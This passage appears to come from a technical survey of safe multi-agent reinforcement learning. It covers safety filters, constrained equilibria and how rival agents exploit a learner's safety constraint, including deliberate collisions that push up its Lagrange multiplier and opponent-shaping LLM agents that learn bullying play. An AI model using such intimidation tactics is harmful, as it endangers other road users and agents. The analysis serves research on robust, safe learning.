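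The proof assumes that a suitable control always exists within the agent's physical limits, which Xu and colleagues set out to prove for their own filter. It also assumes that no more constraints are active at once than the agent has controls, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent moving in a plane with two controls when three neighbours are at the safety boundary. The braking distance between two agents depends on both of them braking. If their closing speed is 10 m/s and each can brake at 5 m/s², the controller allows 5 metres for braking, but they need 10 metres if only one brakes.

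The paper also claims that its method makes learning stationary, which is true only in a limited sense. In many two-level systems, the lower level keeps learning, so the same target leads to different results over time. Here the lower-level controller is fixed, so the probability of reaching each next state, given all the agents' targets, stays the same. But the other agents' planners keep learning, so they remain a source of nonstationarity.

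### Deadlock and needless intervention

A filter that blocks unsafe actions can prevent collisions without helping agents get past each other to their goals. In tests of constraint-manifold control with the learned planner replaced by a simple rule for heading towards the goal, the safe controller kept at least 96.9% of agents safe in all six tasks, but agents often got stuck or took poor routes. In a task where agents have to spread out over several goals, only 49% reached one safely, compared with 87% with the learned planner. In a task with car-like agents, adding the safe controller to the simple rule raised the share that stayed safe from 61% to 97% but lowered the share that safely reached a goal from 59% to 55%.

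Crude models of a vehicle's shape can also cause deadlock. Many barriers treat each vehicle as a disc. A disc that covers a car 4.6 metres long and 2 metres wide is about 5 metres across, so two cars passing in adjacent 3.5-metre lanes would appear to overlap. Xu and colleagues use the exact rectangles instead, which lets cars pass each other in narrow lanes.

A barrier can even bring vehicles closer together. *Model-Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers* (Squires, Konda and colleagues, 2021) studies fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air. Its barriers calculate how close two aircraft would come if both began a set evading manoeuvre now. In one version, both aircraft circle in the same direction. Suppose they are flying towards each other on parallel paths and would pass 200 metres apart, each with the other on its left. The turning radius is 100 metres and the safety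 distance is 30 metres. If both began to circle left when they were about 200 metres apart along their direction of flight, they would collide. The barrier therefore treats this point as unsafe and steers the aircraft across each other's paths, so that they pass on the right at barely more than 30 metres. They still keep the safety distance, but they have much less room for wind or errors than they would without the barrier.

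In another version, the evading manoeuvre is to keep flying straight. Two aircraft pointing at each other then count as unsafe at any distance, even if they have plenty of time to turn. Squires and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by pointing their aircraft so that another has to change course.

One proposal is to learn a less restrictive barrier from simulated flights. The learning algorithm uses the filtered flight controller as the new evading manoeuvre, records how close the aircraft come to each other and fits a new barrier to the results. In theory, each repetition can only add to the set of safe states. However, a learned barrier contains errors and may classify a dangerous state as safe, so it no longer strictly guarantees safety.

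### Why the protected agent gives way

The guarantees that still hold when an agent is outside the scheme are those that don't depend on its cooperation. A separate shield meets this condition if its model includes everything the other agent can do. A worst-case barrier does too, if its bounds on the other agent are correct and the protected agent always has enough speed or braking power to respond. The contracts and the filter for connected cars depend on the other agent's cooperation, as does the constraint-manifold controller when it relies on both agents to brake.

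To be safe whatever B does, A may take an action only if nothing B does could make it harmful. At the crossing, A therefore always yields and never gets the reward of 2 for going first, even when B would have waited.

The same effect occurs in real traffic, even though it has gaps. Suppose A needs four seconds to clear the crossing and cars approach at 10 metres per second, 50 metres apart. If A assumes that they keep their speed, it needs a gap of 40 metres and can cross. If it assumes that the next driver might accelerate at 3 m/s² for all four seconds, it needs 64 metres and never crosses. A designer can reduce the margin for drivers who have so far behaved predictably, but the guarantee then depends on their behaviour again.

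## Is there a stable outcome among self-interested agents with constraints?

Vehicles from different companies have no common reward to maximise, and nobody decides the order in which they learn. At best, learning settles on policies that no agent has an incentive to change. Whether such policies exist depends largely on whether one agent can prevent another from staying within its limit.

### When one agent's options depend on another's choice

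Let Rᵢ(π) and Cᵢ(π) be agent i's expected total reward and cost when the agents follow the joint policy π, and let dᵢ be its limit. A joint policy π* is a constrained Nash equilibrium, or generalised Nash equilibrium, if two conditions hold for every agent i:

Cᵢ(π*) ≤ dᵢ

Rᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ Rᵢ(π*) for every πᵢ with Cᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ dᵢ

At equilibrium, every agent is within its limit, and no agent can gain by switching to another policy that also meets its limit. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, use this definition for games in which each agent has its own costs and limits. An agent that changes its policy has to respect only its own limit, even if the change pushes another agent over its own.

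At the crossing, where only A has a limit, there are three equilibria. In two of them, one vehicle always goes and the other always yields. In the third, A goes in 1/11 of encounters and B in 1.1%, so they collide in exactly 0.1%. B earns the same from going as from yielding. A would earn more by going more often, but that would break its limit. Without the limit, both vehicles would go in 1/11 of encounters in the third equilibrium and collide in 0.8%.

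A can always meet this limit by yielding. But suppose the limit also counted rear-end collisions, and the driver behind hit A in 0.2% of encounters whatever A did. A would have no permitted policy, so no equilibrium could include that driver's behaviour.

### Conditions for existence

Altman and Shwartz introduced constrained Markov games in 2000 and gave sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist with finitely many states and actions. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) cites an existence theorem for agents with their own coupled constraints that relies on a "strong Slater's condition". Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau state the standard Slater condition, which requires that whatever policies the others use, each agent has a policy that keeps its cost strictly below its limit. Their own theorem, which allows infinitely many states,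 also assumes this condition and therefore excludes the rear-end example.

The word "strictly" also matters, because existence proofs usually need best responses to change gradually. A limit of zero violates this requirement, since A could go as often as it liked if B always yielded, but not at all if B went even once in a million encounters. With a limit of 0.001, the share of encounters in which A may go shrinks smoothly as B goes more often. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even with a limit of zero, the crossing has the two equilibria in which one vehicle always goes and the other always yields.

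If the condition fails, there may be no equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives an example, which can be pictured as a game between two vehicles. Each vehicle sets the brightness of its headlights between 0 and 1 and prefers them as dim as possible. The lights help only the other driver, so each vehicle meets its own safety limit when the other's brightness is at least 0.5. Whenever both limits hold, either vehicle can gain by switching its lights off, and doing so doesn't break its own limit. If both do this, both violate their limits and neither can fix that alone. No pair of settings is an equilibrium, even though every reward and cost in the game is linear.

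If both vehicles were bound by both limits, each would have to keep its own lights at 0.5 or more, and both setting them to 0.5 would be an equilibrium. Many existence results therefore deal with shared constraints, where every agent must respect the same limits. Jordan and Kamgarpour compare two classic theorems. Debreu's, from 1952, allows each agent its own constraints but assumes that every agent always has a permitted strategy. Rosen's, from 1965, drops this assumption when the constraints are shared, each agent's reward is concave in its own strategy, and the permitted region is jointly convex. Joint convexity means that a point halfway between any two permitted joint strategies is also permitted.

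The crossing fails Rosen's test even if the collision limit applies to both vehicles, because the set of permitted policy pairs is not convex. A may always go if B goes in only 0.1% of encounters, and the reverse is also permitted. Halfway between these two policy pairs, each vehicle goes in about half of encounters and they collide in about a quarter of encounters, which exceeds the limit.

Jordan and Kamgarpour replace joint convexity with a weaker requirement called playerwise concavity. With the other agents' strategies fixed, the midpoint between any two permitted strategies of one agent must also be permitted. Whenever one or more limits are reached, each agent must also be able to move below all of them at once by changing only its own strategy. The crossing meets both requirements, because for a fixed q the collision rate pq is linear in p, and either vehicle can reduce it by going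 less often.

The permitted region in their theorem may consist of separate pieces. In one example, two agents each pick a number between 0 and 1, and both numbers must be clearly on the same side of 0.5. An agent that picks exactly 0.5 leaves the other with no permitted choice, so Debreu's theorem doesn't apply, and neither does Rosen's. The proof covers one piece at a time, with the agents choosing their best responses in sequence because simultaneous changes could take them outside it. Each piece can shrink continuously to a single point while staying within its original boundaries, which is enough for a fixed-point theorem to guarantee an equilibrium.

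Shared limits can also produce many equilibria. If the limit of 0.001 applies to both vehicles, every pair of policies in which each goes in between 1.1% and 9.1% of encounters and the collision rate is exactly 0.001 is an equilibrium. Each vehicle would gain by going more often, but that would push the collision rate above the limit unless the other went less often.

These results cover games played once. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave Markov games to future work, because an agent's total reward over many steps is generally not concave in its policy. Two other papers seek weaker guarantees instead. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* allows for uncertainty about the environment and proves that a relaxed kind of equilibrium exists. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* considers budgets that agents must respect at every moment, and computes equilibria that respect them approximately.

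### Equilibria with a common signal

A coordinating device, such as a traffic light, makes it easier to guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023) consider games where only some probability distributions over joint actions are permitted. A device and the agents' responses to it form a constrained correlated equilibrium if the resulting distribution is permitted and no agent can gain by switching to another response that also results in a permitted distribution. Their paper, *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, proves that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game if the set of permitted distributions is non-empty, closed and convex.

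A cap on the probability of a collision satisfies this condition. If two traffic light programmes each keep collisions to at most 0.1% of encounters, so does a light that picks one of the two at random. This works because the light coordinates both vehicles, whereas averaging each vehicle's policy separately gave the 25% collision rate above.

Boufous and colleagues also give an example with no equilibrium. The first number in each cell is the row player's reward:

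| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Down** | 3, 0 | 0, 5 |

The constraint requires the players to use one joint action with certainty. From Up and Left, the row player gains by switching to Down. The column player then gains by switching to Right, the row player by returning to Up, and the column player by returning to Left. All these switches are permitted, so none of the four joint actions is stable. The permitted set is non-empty and closed, but it isn't convex, because a coin toss between two permitted joint actions is forbidden. Without the constraint, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players randomise. A designer who bans randomising may therefore remove the only stable outcome.

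Constraints also make it matter more which changes of strategy an agent may consider. Suppose the limit applies to both vehicles at the crossing, and a device independently tells each one to go in 2% of encounters. If both obey, they collide in 0.04% of encounters. If a vehicle can only adopt a fixed response to each signal, any change that makes it go more often makes it go at least 98% of the time, which breaks the limit. Always yielding earns less than obeying, so neither vehicle can gain by changing its response. But a vehicle that randomised and went in 5% of encounters would earn more and stay within the limit. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* notes that considering only deterministic changes leads to a weaker notion of equilibrium.

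### Why multipliers can fail and taking turns can work

Some of the strongest learning results are for constrained Markov potential games, which Alatur and colleagues introduced. As in the potential games described earlier, when one agent changes its policy, a single function Φ changes by the same amount as that agent's payoff. The limits are coupled and apply to all agents. Any joint policy that maximises Φ within the limits is a constrained Nash equilibrium, because any permitted policy change that benefited the agent making it would also raise Φ.

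A Lagrange multiplier seems well suited to this problem. For any fixed λ, subtracting λ times the cost from every agent's reward gives an ordinary potential game, which existing algorithms can handle. But strong duality can fail, as mentioned earlier, and Alatur and colleagues prove this with a small team game. Each of two agents picks action 1 or 2, and both receive the reward in the table:

| | Second agent picks 1 | Second agent picks 2 |
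|---|---|---|
| **First agent picks 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **First agent picks 2** | 2 | 4 |

The cost is 1 if both agents pick action 2 and 0 otherwise, and its average must not exceed 1/2. Under the best independent policies, each agent picks action 2 with probability √(1/2), or about 0.71. The average cost is then exactly 1/2 and the reward is about 3.09.

No multiplier leads the agents there. If λ is below 1, they do best by always picking action 2, which has twice the allowed cost. If λ is above 1, they do best by always picking action 1, which earns only 3. At λ = 1, these two options are equally good and better than any independent mixture. Choosing between them with a shared coin toss would earn 3.5 at an average cost of 1/2, but agents that act independently can't share a coin toss. Alatur and colleagues found the same problem in a grid world where two agents had to keep their expected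 number of collisions within 0.1. In one solution of the multiplier problem, the agents collided every time.

Feng, Dorothy and Fu nevertheless report a Slater condition that ensures strong duality in Markov potential games with a shared constraint. Being able to keep the cost strictly below the limit cannot be enough on its own, because in the example above either agent can reduce the cost to zero whatever the other does. The two results are compatible only if theirs relies on a further assumption, such as letting the agents randomise jointly.

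Another option is to let the policies change over time. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) solves a sequence of games with updated multipliers, and together the solutions form a nonstationary equilibrium. In the example, agents could alternate between both picking 1 and both picking 2. This would satisfy the limit over time, but every second round would have twice the permitted cost.

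Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm in which agents change policies one at a time, starting from a joint policy within the limits. In each round, every agent computes its best permitted policy while the others keep theirs fixed, which is an ordinary single-agent problem. Only the agent with the largest gain switches, and the algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than ε/2. Each switch raises Φ by more than ε/2, and Φ is bounded, so with n agents, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs at most 2nH/ε rounds to come within ε of an equilibrium.

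If both vehicles at the crossing are bound by the limit and start by always yielding, only one of them switches to always going, and the other then has no reason to change.

The starting policy has to be within the limits because the agents could otherwise get stuck outside them, with no agent able to fix the problem alone. With a single constraint, a suitable start is easy to compute by minimising the cost as if one planner controlled all the agents. In general it can be very hard, and Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a proof that finding a permitted joint strategy is NP-hard even for two players with fairly simple coupled constraints.

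When the agents must learn the environment from samples, the guarantee again assumes that each agent can stay strictly below its limit whatever the others do. The number of samples needed grows with 1/ζ², where ζ is the margin below its limit that an agent can always secure. At the crossing, ζ is at most 0.001, which contributes a factor of at least a million. The scheme also requires companies to keep their vehicles' policies fixed while a competitor's vehicle learns, which they may have little reason to agree to.

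### Staying within the limit on the way

*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* doesn't require agents to take turns, but according to Jordan and Kamgarpour, it doesn't guarantee that the agents respect the limits while they learn. Their own algorithm guarantees this for potential games played once. Each agent adds η log(room left under the limit) to its reward, where η is a small positive number. At the crossing with a shared limit, the room left is 0.001 − pq. As the room left approaches zero, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which pushes both vehicles away from the limit.

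All agents change their strategies at the same time, in small steps that shrink as they get closer to the constraint limits. If they start strictly within the limits, they never leave them, and they come within ε of an equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³. In one simulation, five players routed traffic through a network and always kept every link within its capacity. The theorem assumes that each agent knows exactly how its own strategy affects its reward and the constraints, whereas a reinforcement learner has to estimate this from noisy experience.

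*Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026) uses a barrier for the same purpose. Each player continuously adjusts its decision to lower its own cost, and a correction keeps their joint decision within shared linear limits. The closer the joint decision is to a limit, the more slowly it may approach it, as with the boats described earlier. In one version, each player communicates only with its neighbours and estimates everyone else's decisions.

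A shared limit can create many equilibria, and this method finds the one where every player has the same multiplier. In an electricity market, this means everyone pays the same price for the scarce resource. At the crossing with a shared limit, the same rule would select the equilibrium in the range given earlier where each vehicle goes in 3.2% of encounters. However, the theorem doesn't cover the crossing, because the collision rate there is a product of the two vehicles' choices and so isn't linear. The theorem also assumes that costs are convex and that the players' incentives are similar enough for only one such equilibrium to exist.

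### What one agent can secure on its own

All of these methods require every agent to follow the same procedure. If B may do anything, A can be judged against its best reward in hindsight, which is the most it could have earned with a single fixed policy, within its limit, had it known in advance how often B would go. Without a constraint, the adversarial bandit algorithms described earlier come close to this standard. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that no algorithm can meet this standard in general while also keeping its long-run average cost within a limit, if that cost depends on the opponent's actions.

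The crossing shows the difficulty. Suppose B goes at random in 0.2% of encounters, and A doesn't know how long this will last. If B never changes, A can go in at most half of encounters without exceeding its collision limit, which earns it about 1.49 on average. B waits until A's record is within the limit and then yields for the same number of encounters again, and A can earn at most 2 in each. Over both phases, A averages at most about 1.74. But B has gone in only 0.1% of all encounters, so in hindsight A could have gone every time and still met its limit, with a collision rate of exactly 0.001 and an average reward of 1.988.

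A could gamble on this and go every time from the start. If B then continues as before, A collides at twice its allowed rate. B can also keep repeating the two phases, making them longer each time, so that the shortfall in A's average reward does not disappear over time.

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu also worked out how much reward a learner can secure. Plotting A's best reward in hindsight against how often B goes gives a curve. In the long run, A can secure the reward given by the highest convex curve that never rises above that one, and with a single constraint it cannot secure more. When B goes in 0.1% of encounters, this reward is about 1.74, which matches the example.

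If A's cost depended only on its own actions, A would have the same permitted policies whatever B did. Each policy's reward would be a straight line on the graph, and the best reward in hindsight would be the highest of these lines at each point. That curve is already convex, so A could match it.

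## How can one agent profit from another's constraint?

If A's collision cost depends on what B does, B can restrict the reward A can secure, as the two-phase example showed. B may also earn more itself when A, to stay within its limit, yields in encounters where it would otherwise have gone.

### Exploitability and the gain from a constraint

In game theory, exploitability is roughly what an opponent could gain over equilibrium play by choosing its best response. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for research on games, defines a player's incentive to deviate as the reward from its best response minus the reward from its current policy, with the other players' policies fixed. For two players whose rewards always add up to the same total, exploitability is the average of their incentives. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026)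 uses the same average for any number of players. This average is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose at random and win nothing on average. If one player shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who always makes the best reply wins 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round on average. If the opponent currently chooses at random, the player who favors heads can gain nothing by changing strategy, so the average of the two players' possible gains is 0.1.

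In large games nobody can compute the best response exactly. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) therefore fixes one agent's policy, which turns the game into a single-agent problem, and trains an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. The trained opponent may not learn the best response, so the result can understate how exploitable the policy is.

Exploitability works well as a measure in zero-sum games, but it does not detect how A could lose out to B at the crossing. If B always goes and A always yields, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so exploitability is zero even though B earns 2 in every encounter and A earns nothing.

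To find out what B gets from A's constraint, we have to compare two situations:

gain due to the constraint = B's reward with A's constraint in place − B's reward without it

Both rewards are for the policies the agents settle on, because A and B may each behave differently without the constraint. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) uses a similar comparison for agents that can pay each other. An agent counts as exploited if its reward plus the payments it receives is less than it would have earned by learning on its own. This can happen if another agent pays it to take on a job that lowers its own reward, then stops paying once its policy has settled. Agents that could refuse payments avoided exploitation but usually stopped cooperating as well.

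Chelărescu's metric measures the victim's loss, while the formula above measures the rival's gain. The two can differ, since a constraint that makes A drive slowly on an empty road makes A worse off without benefiting B.

The gain also depends on which equilibrium would have occurred without the constraint. Suppose that with the constraint, B always goes and A always yields, so B earns 2. The crossing has three equilibria without it:

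| Outcome without the constraint | B's reward | B's gain due to the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A always goes, B always yields | 0 | 2 |
| Each goes in 1/11 of encounters | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| B always goes, A always yields | 2 | 0 |

A's constraint appears to give B everything if we pick the first row and nothing if we pick the last. To choose between them, we need to know what the agents would have learned without the constraint.

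### The crossing, solved

The following solution is an illustration, not a model of real traffic. It assumes that the vehicles meet many times, that A knows how often B goes, and that A adapts faster than B.

If A goes with probability p, B earns −10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 12p by going and 1 − p by yielding. B prefers to yield only if p is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. The rewards are symmetrical, so without a constraint A also prefers to go unless B goes in more than 9.1% of encounters.

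Under the constraint, A may go in at most 0.001/q of encounters, where q is the probability that B goes. When q is above 0.011, this share is below 1/11, which is too small to make yielding worthwhile for B.

| B goes in | A goes in, without the limit | B then prefers to | A goes in, with the limit | B then prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | yield | 20% | yield |
| 1.1% | 100% | yield | 9.1% | either |
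| 2.5% | 100% | yield | 4% | go |
| 5% | 100% | yield | 2% | go |
| 10% | 0% | go | 0% | go |

The constraint lowers the tipping point from 9.1% to 1.1%, where the tipping point is how often B must go before going becomes its better choice. In the earlier case, A goes and B yields, but here B also goes by accident in 2.5% of encounters while exploring. Without the constraint, A keeps going, and B learns from the collisions not to go. With it, A has to cut back to going in 4% of encounters. B then does better by going, with an expected payoff of 2 − 0.48 = 1.52, compared with 0.96 for yielding.

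B therefore goes more often, which forces A to go even less. When B goes in 5% of encounters, A may go in only 2%, and B's expected payoff from going is 1.76. Once B goes in more than 9.1% of encounters, A prefers to yield even without the constraint, because it loses 10 in a collision. Eventually B always goes and A always yields, except when A explores.

B didn't plan this or know that A had a limit. It only had to explore in more than 2.2% of encounters, because half of its random choices are to go. Without the constraint, B would have had to explore in more than 18%.

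The outcome in which A always yields is an equilibrium even without the constraint, but the constraint makes learning much more likely to end there. Suppose B's initial probability of going is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%. Without the constraint, B ends up with the crossing in about 9% of cases and earns 0.18 on average, compared with 89% and 1.78 with the constraint. Averaged over these starting points, B gains 1.6 per encounter from the constraint, which is more informative than any single row of the first table.

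A could stop the slide and teach B to yield by going in more than 1/11 of encounters while B still went in 2.5% of them. But the vehicles would then collide in at least 0.23% of encounters, more than twice the limit set by A's constraint.

Stricter constraints strengthen B's position further. Under the worst-case and hard versions described earlier, A almost never goes or always yields, so B does best by going every time, from the start.

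### Pushing up the multiplier

A learning agent would not usually calculate 0.001/q. If it uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, it responds to collisions after they happen, and B can influence that response.

When the limit is strict, λ rises quickly but falls slowly. If A updates it after every encounter, one collision raises it as much as 999 safe encounters lower it, or 99 if the limit were 0.01. A collision has a cost of 1 whichever vehicle was at fault, so A becomes more cautious even after a collision that B caused on purpose.

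A starts to yield when λ is above 1/q − 11. The learner in the earlier example always goes at first, updates λ after every 1,000 encounters and uses a step size of 100. If B deliberately goes in 3% of encounters (q = 0.03), λ has to pass about 22. Each update adds 2.9, so this takes eight updates and about 240 collisions. Each collision lowers B's reward by 10 compared with yielding, so B loses about 2,400 in total. B then goes every time and receives 2 per encounter instead of 0, which makes up the loss after about 1,200 encounters.

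With a step size of 1,000, one update adds 29. About 30 collisions are then enough, and B recovers its losses within 150 encounters. In the robot experiments described earlier, a tenfold increase in the step size brought the robots within a tight speed limit. At the crossing, the same change makes A much easier to intimidate. *Reactivity and safe learning in multi-agent systems* (2006) describes a similar general trade-off, in which learners that respond faster to other agents are also more sensitive to noise.

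B can run such a campaign even against an unconstrained A. If A re-estimates q after every 1,000 encounters, B can go in 10% of them, and A will yield out of self-interest after about 100 collisions. With the step size of 100, a constrained A yields after about 80 collisions when B goes in 8% of encounters, so the constraint spares a bold B only about 20 collisions. The constraint matters more when the multiplier adjusts quickly, or when B goes only by accident and would never have reached the 9.1% needed to make an unconstrained A yield.

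### Forced yields and forced halts

At the crossing, B profits by forcing A to yield. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist who can profit in the same way when meeting a vehicle at a zebra crossing. The cyclist can yield, dismount and walk, or cycle across, and can tell whether the vehicle drives itself. The vehicle can go or stop.

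In their model, stopping is always the best choice for the autonomous vehicle, so the cyclist always cycles and gets a payoff of 20. With a human driver there are several equilibria. In one, the driver goes and the cyclist yields and gets 8. In another, the cyclist yields in 94% of encounters and the driver stops in 97%, which gives the cyclist about 6. In a third, the driver stops and the cyclist gets 20, as with the autonomous vehicle. Replacing the human driver with an autonomous vehicle therefore gains the cyclist 12, 14 or nothing, depending on which equilibrium is the baseline.

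Michieli and Badia also simulated the game with different shares of autonomous vehicles and found fewer collisions as that share rose. Pedestrians and cyclists could thus become safer and come to dominate the road.

However, the autonomous vehicle always stops in this model because of the payoffs that Michieli and Badia chose. It gets more from stopping than from going even when the cyclist yields, so by its own payoffs it loses nothing when the cyclist takes advantage of it. Michieli and Badia then add a fine for crossing out of turn, but they also change the vehicle's payoffs. In the only equilibrium of the new game, the cyclist yields and the vehicle goes. If the vehicle still preferred to stop, the fine would make the cyclist yield, and both would wait.

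Some constraints make an agent stop whenever something comes too close. For example, a delivery robot might have to halt for ten seconds each time another robot passes within a metre. A rival that passes that close 60 times an hour would keep it halted for ten minutes of every hour. Unlike a driver who takes the right of way, the rival profits from these halts only if the two robots compete for the same deliveries.

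A rival can even control where an agent goes if the agent's filter keeps a safe distance. The boats described earlier must retreat as fast as another boat approaches once the two are 15 metres apart. A rival advancing steadily at one metre per second could therefore force such a boat back about 60 metres in a minute.

### Shifting the burden and breaking the limit

When several agents share a limit on total cost, one of them can use up most of it and leave the others to be careful. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the agents are already at the limit and some raise the cost slightly, the others have to lower it to stay within the limit.

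Suppose both vehicles at the crossing must keep their collision rate within 0.001. If each goes in 3.2% of encounters, each earns about 0.99. If B goes in 9.1% instead, A has to cut back to 1.1%. B then earns 1.07 and A earns 0.91, so B gains exactly what A loses, while the collision rate stays the same. Both outcomes are equilibria that respect the limit, so a check for violations would not flag B's behaviour.

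A rival can also make it impossible for an agent to meet its limit. At the crossing, A can normally avoid a collision by yielding. But if A explores by picking at random in 1% of encounters, it goes in at least 0.5% of them. If B always goes and A yields whenever it isn't exploring, they still collide in 0.5% of encounters, which is five times A's limit. A's multiplier then keeps rising, as in the earlier case where both vehicles explored.

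B still earns 1.94 per encounter, but it would get almost as much from any vehicle that yields, so the extra profit has to come from what happens to A. For example, A's operator might withdraw it from the route because of its collision record, and B could take over A's passengers. This way of profiting therefore depends more than the others on rules outside the game, such as who investigates collisions and whether they consider fault.

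### Algorithms that take advantage of learners

Researchers have built several algorithms that profit from their opponents' learning. The opponents in the experiments below have no safety constraints, so the results show how much an agent can gain from an opponent's learning alone.

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested a simple strategy called Bully. Bully works out the opponent's best response to each of its actions, then plays the action that gives it the highest reward given that response in every round. It always goes straight in their version of chicken, where a player gets 3.5 for going straight while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 1.5 for swerving alone and 1 in a crash.

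Bully earned 3.375 per round against the simplest kind of Q-learner over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, averaged over 100 experiments. This matches the expected payoff against an opponent that has learned to swerve but still goes straight in 5% of rounds because of exploration. Two of these Q-learners playing each other earned only about 2.45 each, because either could end up as the one that swerves. Littman and Stone conclude that in chicken there is "an incentive to act stupid", since a player who visibly fails to learn makes the other one adapt. Two players who both understand this face a second game of chicken, in which each puts off learning for as long as possible.

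If A has a collision limit, it cannot play Bully for long. Against a B that always goes, A would use up its collision allowance for 1,000 encounters in just one encounter. B can therefore expect to outlast A, whereas two unconstrained vehicles would each have reason to fear that the other would hold out.

Littman and Stone's other algorithm, Godfather, makes an offer backed by a threat. It chooses a joint action that gives each player more than that player can guarantee alone, and plays its part as long as the opponent does too. If the opponent deviates, Godfather plays the action that limits the opponent to the lowest reward. In chicken, Godfather earned 2.95 against a Q-learner that could remember its own last action, close to the 3 that each player gets when both swerve. But its threat is to go straight, which causes a crash unless the opponent swerves. A collision limit makes this threat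 much harder to carry out.

Chang and Kaelbling, in *Playing is believing*, designed PHC-Exploiter to take advantage of how slowly an opponent learns. It targets opponents that use policy hill climbing (PHC), which shifts probability in small fixed steps towards the action that currently looks best. The exploiter watches the opponent's actions to estimate its policy and how fast that policy changes. It plays a decoy policy until the opponent adapts to it, then switches at once to the best response and wins until the opponent catches up. Then it starts again with a new decoy.

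In matching pennies, the exploiter loses an average of 1/6 per round in the decoy phase and earns 1/2 per round in the winning phase. If the phases are equally long, it earns 1/6 per round overall, while equilibrium play would earn nothing. In an experiment where it had to estimate the opponent's policy and learning speed from windows of 5,000 rounds, it earned 0.08 per round, about half as much. A multiplier that rises quickly and falls slowly might be an easier target, because the exploiter would have longer to profit before A's caution wore off.

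Banerjee and Peng showed that an exploiter can itself lose, in repeated games, to some opponents it should have been able to beat. They attribute this to reactivity, the speed at which a learner adapts to an unexpected change in the other agent's policy. Their paper, *Reactivity and safe learning in multi-agent systems*, also argues that nobody can design a learner that deliberately avoids exploitation.

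Later methods, known as opponent shaping, learn how to influence other learners instead of following a fixed plan. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes two main approaches. One, used by LOLA, looks only one learning step ahead.

M-FOS treats the opponent's course of learning as a larger game. An outer agent chooses the policy that an inner agent uses in each episode, the opponent learns between episodes, and the outer agent maximises its reward over the whole series. It can therefore accept losses now to shape how the opponent behaves later. SHAPER simplifies M-FOS by combining the two agents in one network whose memory carries over between episodes.

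| Algorithm | What it needs | How it influences the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Bully | Both players' rewards | Never changes its action |
| Godfather | Both players' rewards, the opponent's last action | Punishes any departure from its offer |
| PHC-Exploiter | The opponent's past actions, a slow learner | Plays a decoy, then switches |
| LOLA | The opponent's learning rule and parameters | Anticipates the next learning step |
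| M-FOS, SHAPER | Many episodes against a learner | Learns which behaviour shapes it best |

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this second approach to language models. In their method, ShapeLLM, the shaping agent gets a short text that lists how often each joint action has occurred. The two agents play five episodes of 20 rounds each. The opponent updates its policy after every episode, while the shaping agent updates only after the last one. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters.

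When both copies learned in the ordinary way, each earned 2.00 on average in chicken. Every run settled on one player going straight and the other swerving, but the winner varied between runs. When one copy was a shaper, it earned 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. The shaper had in effect learned to play Bully, because early in training it began to swerve much less often, which forced the opponent to swerve instead. In a control test, giving an ordinary learner the same kind of summary for the current episode was not enough to produce the effect.

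This resembles the crossing with its constraint. Without a shaper, either equilibrium could occur, but a stubborn shaper selects the one it prefers. A natural extension would be to train a shaper against an opponent with a multiplier and measure how much less stubborn the shaper needs to be. The published results cover only one small model and two-player games with two actions per player.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that works with PPO and with more than two agents. It adds a term to the agent's learning signal that multiplies the agent's past advantages by the other agents' present ones. The term favours actions that also benefit the others if the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that harm them if it has done worse. A vehicle trained this way could reward drivers who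 let it pass and obstruct those who don't.

### Shared goals remove the motive

All of these routes require B to gain from A's loss. Suppose B also values A's reward, with weight w. Going while A yields is then worth 2 to B, and yielding while A goes is worth 2w, so B gains 2 − 2w by taking the right of way. In a fleet with a common reward, w = 1 and this gain is zero, so the vehicles have no incentive to exploit each other, although exploration may still push a constrained vehicle into yielding by accident.

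When agents share interests, one agent's stubbornness can help both. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested stag hunt, a game in which two players earn most by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. Two ordinary learners earned 1.30 on average because they settled for hares in 90% of runs. When a shaper played a learner, both earned 3.96. In a similar game, Littman and Stone found that two simple Q-learners earned about 1.4 each, while Bully earned 2.85 out of a possible 3 against a Q-learner. Bully always cooperated, and the Q-learner soon began to cooperate too. The algorithms that exploit an opponent in chicken therefore lead it to cooperate when the rewards are different.

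### When a constraint strengthens its holder

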